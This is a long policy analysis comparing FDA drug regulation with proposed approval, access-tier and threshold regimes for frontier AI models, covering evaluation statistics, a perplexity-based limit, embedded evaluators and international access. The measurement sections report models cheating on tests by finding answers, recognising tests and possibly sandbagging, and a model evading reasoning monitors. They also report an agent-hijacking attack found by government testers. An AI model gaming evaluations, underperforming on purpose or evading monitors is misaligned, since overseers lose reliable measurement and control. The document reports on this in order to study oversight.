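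The difference in the third row is real, but some drug programmes also protect people other than the patient. Sodium oxybate, a sleep-disorder drug, is a form of GHB, which criminals have used to sedate victims. Under its REMS, a certified pharmacy handles prescriptions and checks each patient's records for signs of misuse, such as prescriptions from several doctors. An AI developer does much the same when it monitors approved accounts for suspicious requests.

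The sodium oxybate programme also helped delay a competing drug, because Jazz Pharmaceuticals patented the computer system behind it and put the patent on an FDA list. In 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the company to take the patent off the list. A law on AI access tiers could prevent similar delays to competitors by requiring developers to share their vetting systems on fair terms.

Certificates don't guarantee compliance, either. A REMS for fast-acting fentanyl products was meant to restrict them to patients whose bodies had already adapted to strong opioids, because a normal dose could kill anyone else. In 2019 researchers who had obtained the programme's reports estimated that between 35% and 55% of patients did not meet this condition, even though doctors had signed forms saying they understood the rules. The FDA later added a check on actual use by requiring doctors to document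 the patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription.

### Drug companies' money and the FDA's deadlines

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on their applications. Congress set up the arrangement in 1992, when the agency was short of reviewers and patients waited years for new medicines. In the 2025 financial year, user fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on reviewing prescription drugs, according to its *Financial Report to Congress*.

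The law has several protections against undue influence. The FDA pools the fees, so a company doesn't directly pay the staff who review its drug. The company owes the fee whether or not the drug is approved. About 80% of the money is meant to come from annual charges on drugs already on sale. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviews, which was $288 million in 2025. It spent $399 million of taxpayers' money that year.

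In 2025, the FDA charged about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data. A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt. Companies paid no fee for about 43% of applications that year, counting each half-fee application as half an application. An AI body that charged for reviews could offer similar waivers to avoid shutting out small developers.

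But the FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. The current authority ends on 30 September 2027, according to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies. Companies can't withhold money over a single decision, but they can press for faster reviews at each renewal. BIO credits the fees with largely ending the delays that once kept new drugs from American patients. Average approval times did fall, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

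In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether this speed made drugs less safe. The FDA had promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months. The researchers compared drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, counting how many in each group later had serious safety problems.

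They found that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Very few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, drugs approved at other times would be an unusual comparison group. Carpenter corrected some errors and published new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both the old and new figures.

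| Share of drugs with a withdrawal or black box warning | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, a disagreement over four or five warnings can change the result substantially. Carpenter admitted leaving out that many, and said the FDA had missed some of them too.

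In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with more years and more kinds of safety problem, and again found a link. They suggested that reviewers under time pressure might cut short the final discussions about warnings and safe use. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli corrected what they saw as errors, accounted for other differences between the drugs, and found no statistically significant link.

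A complicated drug may take longer to review and also be more dangerous, which would create a link between deadlines and safety problems even if the deadline did no harm. However, the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and many of those were presumably complicated too. The evidence gives some reason to worry about deadlines but does not prove that they made drugs less safe. It is even weaker evidence against the fees themselves, because an agency funded entirely by taxpayers could also rush to meet a deadline.

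AI reviewers would face the same pressure as FDA reviewers under the 30-day reviews in Executive Order 14409 and Hassabis's plan, but they would have far less time to resolve doubts that arose late in a review. The FDA can extend a review by three months if a company submits major new evidence. An AI reviewer could have one extension of perhaps two weeks if it told the developer which question was still open.

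### How companies and regulators write testing rules together

Drug companies used to repeat similar tests because American, European and Japanese regulators had different requirements. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from the three regions set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to write common guidelines. These cover, for example, how long to test a drug on animals and how to report side effects.

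EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training guide for patients, describes five steps for a new guideline:

1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry agrees on a technical document.
2. The regulators adopt it as a draft and publish it for comment.
3. The working group discusses the comments. An industry expert may have led the work until now, but a regulator has to lead this step.
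4. The regulators alone adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect in its own country or region.

Companies therefore help write the rules but have no vote on the final text. In September 2025, for example, the regulators adopted M14, a guideline on using medical records and similar data to study drug safety, as European Pharmaceutical Review reported.

Until 2015 the founding regulators and industry groups ran ICH together, and an international federation of drug companies housed its secretariat. A reform that year turned ICH into a non-profit association under Swiss law, with its own secretariat and an assembly of all its members. The reform also made it easier for other countries' regulators to join. By November 2025 ICH had 25 members and 41 observers, with Nigeria and South Africa the newest members, according to RQA's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)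 Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers* (2025).

Critics say industry still has too much influence at step 1, where the experts make most of the technical choices. Patient and consumer groups have no comparable seats in the working groups. They can comment on drafts, but ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, notes that comments usually come through industry associations.

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that ICH had loosened some safety tests to get drugs to market sooner. One dispute was over how long to give dogs a drug in long-term toxicity tests. The United States had generally wanted 12 months and the EU had accepted six, and ICH settled on nine. Its experts had examined cases in which harm appeared late and concluded that nine months would be enough for most drugs. A shorter test uses fewer resources and can bring a good drug to patients earlier.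 But nine is halfway between six and 12, so bargaining may have partly determined the number.

ICH is a better model than FINRA for the technical side of SAFA's work. Developers' engineers could help draft a test for network attacks, but only CAISI, AISI and their foreign counterparts could adopt the final version. However, an ICH guideline matters to a drug company because the regulators who adopt it can refuse to approve the company's drugs. CAISI and AISI have no such power over models, so a developer could ignore a test they adopted unless a law or contract required it.

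The pace would also be a problem, because ICH took from 2018 to November 2025 to produce M11, a common template for trial plans.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several writers have proposed an AI regulator modelled on the FDA. The most detailed early study was *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. It proposes requiring developers of large general-purpose models to prove that their models are safe enough, and letting regulators examine the evidence directly at several points before and after release. Compulsory industry fees would help pay for this work. The FDA's experience with user fees supports this funding, as long as the fees don't depend on periodic negotiations over review speed.

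The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more cautious, and draws lessons from the FDA without treating it as a plan to copy. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for serious consideration of an approval system, but lists several things a government would need to do before one could work. It draws on an article by Carpenter (who wrote the deadline study) and Carson Ezell. They thought a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, because the regulated product is hard to define exactly and nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms.

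AI models change after release, which complicates approval. The FDA already deals with a milder version of this problem. A drug company needs permission in advance for a major manufacturing change, but can make a minor one and report it later. By May 2024, the FDA had also authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer of such a device can submit a plan of future changes with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

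A frontier developer could have a similar plan. Suppose a regulator approved a model that completed a test attack in 10% of attempts. The developer could then update the model without a new review as long as the rate stayed below 15% and the model got no new tools. Most small updates would meet those conditions, but OpenAI would still have needed a new review for GPT-6.2 Astra if the update had made the model much better at hacking.

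A more serious difficulty is that no trial population exists for misuse. Drug trials work because their participants resemble the patients who will later take the drug. If one user in a million would use a model to attack a hospital, a trial with 3,000 ordinary users would have a 99.7% chance of including no such person (0.999999³⁰⁰⁰), so it would probably miss the danger. Researchers can give volunteers a harmless version of a dangerous task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. This measures how much the model helps, but not how many people would want to do harm with it. Drug trial participants also agree to take the risk, whereas misuse of a model can harm people who never agreed to it, such as the hospital's patients.

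The FDA's record on misuse is also much weaker than its record on side effects. In 1995 it approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid made by Purdue Pharma, with the claim on its label that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had not tested this in a study. People who wanted the full dose at once crushed the tablets, and the drug became a major cause of the American opioid epidemic. The FDA removed the claim in 2001, by which time the official who oversaw the original review had gone to work for Purdue.

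Under US law, the FDA shares responsibility for controlling the misuse of medicines with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The DEA registers the doctors and pharmacies that handle opioids, limits how much manufacturers can make, and investigates suspicious orders. An approval agency for AI would similarly need help from the NSA and the police.

The FDA also approves a drug for a specific use, judging whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease. It may accept a severe side effect in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill. A general-purpose AI model has no single use to judge. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that AI policy has focused too little on whether the systems work as their developers claim, and has concentrated on risk instead.

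Access tiers offer a way around this, because a regulator could approve one capability for one class of users. It might let certified hospitals and utilities, but not the general public, use a model to look for flaws in their own networks. The developer would first have to show that the model finds serious flaws that existing tools miss. To widen the tier later, the developer would have to report how many of those flaws the first users had repaired and any misuse of the model.

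## Whether outsiders can measure capability well enough

Anyone who enforces a capability threshold has to be able to tell when a model has crossed it, and ten attempts at a test are often too few. AISI gave each version of Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated corporate network, whereas a drug company can run a trial on 3,000 patients before it applies for approval.

### What ten attempts can show

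The earlier version succeeded three times and the later one six times. Over thousands of attempts, their success rates might have been quite different from these results. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten attempts, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes in only about 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely.

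For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the two versions' intervals overlap a great deal. Even if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, testing each one ten times would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the law restricts any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts.

| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Is the true rate at least 50%? |
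|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Almost certainly not |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | Unclear |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Unclear |
| 9 | 55% to 99.7% | Almost certainly |

Any result from two to eight successes leaves it unclear whether the rate is above or below half, so the law must also specify who has the burden of proof. Both versions of Claude Mythos Preview face restrictions if the developer must show that the rate is below half, but neither does if the regulator must show that it is above half.

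Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to pay for more attempts. To pass a ten-attempt test, a model with a true success rate of 30% would have to succeed no more than once, which would happen only 15% of the time. In a test of 100 attempts, it could succeed up to 39 times, so it would pass about 98% of the time. But 100 attempts at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens each could use 10 billion tokens, so a small evaluator would need the developer to supply the computing power.

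The interval accounts only for chance, not for a test network that is easier than a real one or a tester who gave the model poor tools. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators increasingly need to disclose the exact system they tested, its tools, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the resources they allowed and how they checked the results. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a difference between two scores comes from the models or from how they were tested.

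### Cheating and test recognition

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by finding the answers instead of doing the task.

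If a threshold were set at 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it would depend on the scoring rule. A run in which the model found the answers could reasonably count as a failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. But looking for a way around the rules is much of what a hacker does, which is a reason to count the run as a success.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*, a second-hand account, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this in 58% of test scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% for the older Claude Opus 4.1. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

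A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested is most damaging to tests of behaviour, such as whether it lies to users. Recognising a hacking test doesn't help a model complete an attack that is beyond its ability. But the model could deliberately underperform, which would make a low score falsely reassuring.

Hacking tests can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended boundaries of a test. An evaluator therefore needs secure facilities as well as good staff.

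### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure that avoids several of these problems. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. They give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

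log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on for n tokens. Lower scores are better.

Two models predict a line of code with four tokens. One gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. The better model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, so its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

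OpenAI published its own scores. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, they come from a fixed snapshot of company code that the models had not trained on. The third column converts the scores into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to it |
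|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, as yet unknown |

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in a post on 30 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can tell what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade those monitors.

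Neither post gives a figure for the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki also didn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Outsiders could measure monitorability by secretly planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitors catch. A monitor that misses 1% of such examples would have about a 5% chance of catching 300 out of 300. A perfect score on 300 would therefore be fairly good evidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1%, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of.

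### Whether perplexity works as a common scale

Perplexity depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 100-byte passage equally well, with the negative logarithms of their probabilities adding up to 20 for each. The first model splits the passage into 25 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 20/25, or 0.80. The second uses 20 longer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 20/20, or 1.00, which looks worse than GPT-3.5's.

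Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's because both use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, as giving MAI-2 Base a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman suggested that other comparisons might need bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text. On that measure, both models in the example above would score 0.29.

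A model's score in bits per byte still depends on its training data. A model trained mostly on code will do better on a test made of code than one trained mostly on novels, even if the second model is more capable in other areas. A shared test would need varied text that no developer had seen, and a neutral body such as CAISI could keep the test secret and run it.

Training after the first stage is a bigger problem. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Under a perplexity limit, the two models would have counted as nearly equal. Developers that had reached the limit could keep improving their products through later training, and would have a strong commercial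 reason to try.

Log-perplexity is also only loosely linked to dangerous skills. Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, but that nobody could have known this in advance. Most measures of AI have improved over the same years, so we can't conclude from the scores that lower perplexity caused the new skills. Pachocki also doesn't know the lowest possible score. Near that floor, a tiny improvement could represent a large gain in ability, which would make it hard to space the limits sensibly.

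Published reactions were mixed. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of the measurement. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

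Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He noted that the company had said it preferred capability tests, and suggested that legal restrictions around its stock market launch might prevent it from releasing the figures before 14 December.

Perplexity would work best as a first filter, the role Koessler and colleagues give to compute. It doesn't show whether a model can hack into a hospital's computers, but it can be available before anyone has used the model, and it reflects more efficient training methods, which a compute threshold misses.

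### Who can test a model

Government testers can find flaws that a developer missed. In 2025, CAISI staff found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, which produced an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped testing a few days earlier, it might have reported no serious problem.

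CAISI's resources have been more in doubt than its skill. In 2024 Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. The UK's AISI said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Both CAISI and AISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers. Some CAISI officials have reportedly moved to the White House, which puts the testers closer to the people who decide what to restrict.

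METR takes no payment from developers, but it accepts free access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An outsider needs the developer's permission to get access to more than the public version of a closed model.

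Developers usually give that permission under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that limits what the evaluator can reveal. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each company grants access at its own discretion, one release at a time. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next release. Evaluators may also get very little time to examine a model that the company has been using internally for months.

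### What the labs have delivered on embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a longer period and can see training records, code and internal use. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators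 could not independently disclose what it had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. The table draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and a Spanish-language news report, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
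| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed, with a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Inspects the inner workings of models to help fix faults in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

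This is well short of an employee's access. In October, METR said evaluators would ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three safety researchers OpenAI had fired see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

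OpenAI calls this a first phase, and companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Apollo's terms are also better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI agreed not to hide findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions.

But all four projects concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. They could help test the monitorability condition in OpenAI's proposal. None is designed to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold for hacking or biological weapons. Mowshowitz adds that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

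Anthropic gave METR deeper access for a different purpose. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied internal data on unreleased models and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the September pledge. METR's study therefore shows what such access can achieve, but it doesn't fulfil the pledge.

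### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best public example of an outsider measuring a developer against the developer's own threshold, in this case a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, gives METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

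The interval includes 2, so it's unclear from METR's figures whether the pace has doubled. METR also compared the past year with the period just before it, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress in that earlier period was already faster than the 2018–2024 average, an increase of 1.9 times could mean that Anthropic had comfortably passed its threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra interpreted the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already passed it.

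Other outsiders can't fully check her view, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to make faster progress. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator with security clearance.

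### Certifying the process

Developers can test a model earlier and more often than any outsider, but they don't always interpret the evidence well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the survey poor evidence of the overall risk.

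METR's November report illustrates the problem with relying on staff estimates. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the measured pace of progress had less than doubled. Both figures could be accurate, since someone who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. But a company could pick whichever figure put it on the side of a threshold that it preferred.

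Nguyen and colleagues think the science of measurement is too immature to certify a particular model on a particular date. They would instead certify the developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, and state that early results deserve only provisional confidence. An inspector could check that the developer ran the number of attempts it promised, recorded cheating by a published rule and repeated the test after every major update. The certificate would remain useful after the model changed, whereas a single score might not. But like an audit under the White House Accord, the certificate wouldn't show whether the developer's threshold was low enough.

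Outsiders can catch a misleading result without matching the developer's resources. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 10% of a very large number of attempts, and an evaluator repeats the test 20 times under the same conditions. If the reported rate were right, the evaluator would see seven or more successes in only about one in 400 such tests. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but seven successes would give a regulator good grounds to delay the release and ask for the developer's records.

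## Foreign users, allied governments and open-weight models

A regulator can delay a release only in its own market, even when it has good grounds. British hospitals buy American AI models, and hackers who attack those hospitals may use Chinese ones, but British voters have no say over the American and Chinese officials who decide which models to restrict. If the NSA sets the hacking threshold for restricting models too high, a hospital in Leeds may face more attacks, and if it sets the threshold too low, the hospital may lose a tool that could have found flaws in its own network.

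### How allies got access to Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, stayed restricted. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that the Commerce Department's letter lifting the June export controls confined Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were expected to get access, and that the administration had not explained how it chose them.

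Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Anthropic had given an older version, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations, and that some of them, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, could still use it after the June order.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait much longer. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but negotiations over the terms took months, and the US restrictions made them harder. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor Britain's AISI received. ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants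 access* (2026).

IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) conflicts with this account. It reported on 1 July that both models were available in Europe again. That was true of Fable 5, but Business Standard later described foreign access to Mythos as still "in limbo" after the US eased its restrictions.

A foreign hospital or bank can buy the public version of a frontier model, which blocks advanced hacking requests. For greater access, it may have to satisfy both the developer and US officials. Anthropic has opened Project Glasswing to foreign organisations, but it is unclear how many hospitals or banks among them can use Anthropic's most capable models. Without published approval criteria, a hospital in Leeds can't tell what it would have to prove or to whom.

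Allies benefit indirectly from American access. If an approved American company finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the manufacturer repairs it, a hospital in Leeds can install the same repair. But American companies have little reason to examine software that only British hospitals use, or to look for mistakes in how one hospital set up its network. Attackers can also use a published repair to find the original flaw, so an organisation that installs it late may be in more danger than before.

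Allied governments could vet their own organisations. The UK might confirm a hospital's identity, the systems it may test and the security of its accounts, and the US might agree to accept that check. American officials could still refuse an applicant, but they would no longer have to assess thousands of foreign hospitals themselves.

Testing agencies need access so that their governments can judge the risks independently. If AISI can't examine Mythos 5.1, UK ministers have to rely on Anthropic's assessment of the danger to British companies, or on whatever the US government chooses to share.

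The June order also made some governments doubt that they could rely on American models at all. According to IO+, French research minister Philippe Baptiste warned that a sudden "kill switch" threatened work in mathematics and advanced science. In India, Reddy (2026) argued in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that government control of access raised new questions about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without another government's permission.

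### International statements and networks

Governments began at least four joint efforts that could lead to common rules. None of them sets a capability threshold.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it can do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September 2026) | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Urge companies and governments to act | None, though it proposes an institution that would respond to thresholds |
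| Paris call for AI safety and security (9 November 2026) | At first six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | Record voluntary commitments | None |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Discuss safety and set up a way to report serious incidents | None announced |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the US, UK, EU and Japan, but not China | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | None |

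Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September statement. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Kenya, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories.

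The leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

A meeting of governments would not stop a release. Suppose the institution set its threshold at a model taking over a defended corporate network in half of its attempts. The developer or its government would first have to report that a model had reached this level. If they reported it a week before launch, the model might be on sale before the governments had agreed on an agenda. The institution would therefore need early access to test results, which would be hard to get without the United States and China.

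Companies that signed the Paris call include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The call is still open to new signatories.

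The companies promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and keep a way to shut down models under their control. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. A country such as Sierra Leone could then compare models without paying for its own testing laboratory.

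On safety limits, the signatories promise to follow standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each country therefore keeps its own thresholds, and developers in a country without thresholds have none to follow. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that governments could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Britain hopes to pursue the subject further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

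The US–China talks involve the two countries whose developers matter most. Officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, and by mid-October they had made progress on a system to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the warning would come after the incident, and the system would not limit which models either country releases.

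The network of government testing institutes began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has no power over developers, but its technical work could later make a common threshold possible. If the American and British institutes get different scores for the same model, they can compare their tools, attempts and computing budgets to find out why. Governments would still have to agree on what score means a model is too dangerous.

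### What a lead of a few months is worth

Restricting a closed model achieves much less if attackers can soon download an equivalent. Epoch AI put the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at about four months in 2026, and AISI put it at four to seven months on hacking tasks. The June restriction on Fable 5 may have delayed attackers even less, since Anthropic found that a Chinese model already on the market could reproduce the attack that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated.

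A few months can still be useful if defenders use them to repair software. Suppose approved users find a large batch of serious flaws as soon as they get a new model. The table shows how many they would repair before an open-weight equivalent appeared, depending on how quickly they worked.

| Time to repair half of the remaining flaws | Repaired after 4 months | Repaired after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
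| 1 month | 94% | 99% |
| 3 months | 60% | 80% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |

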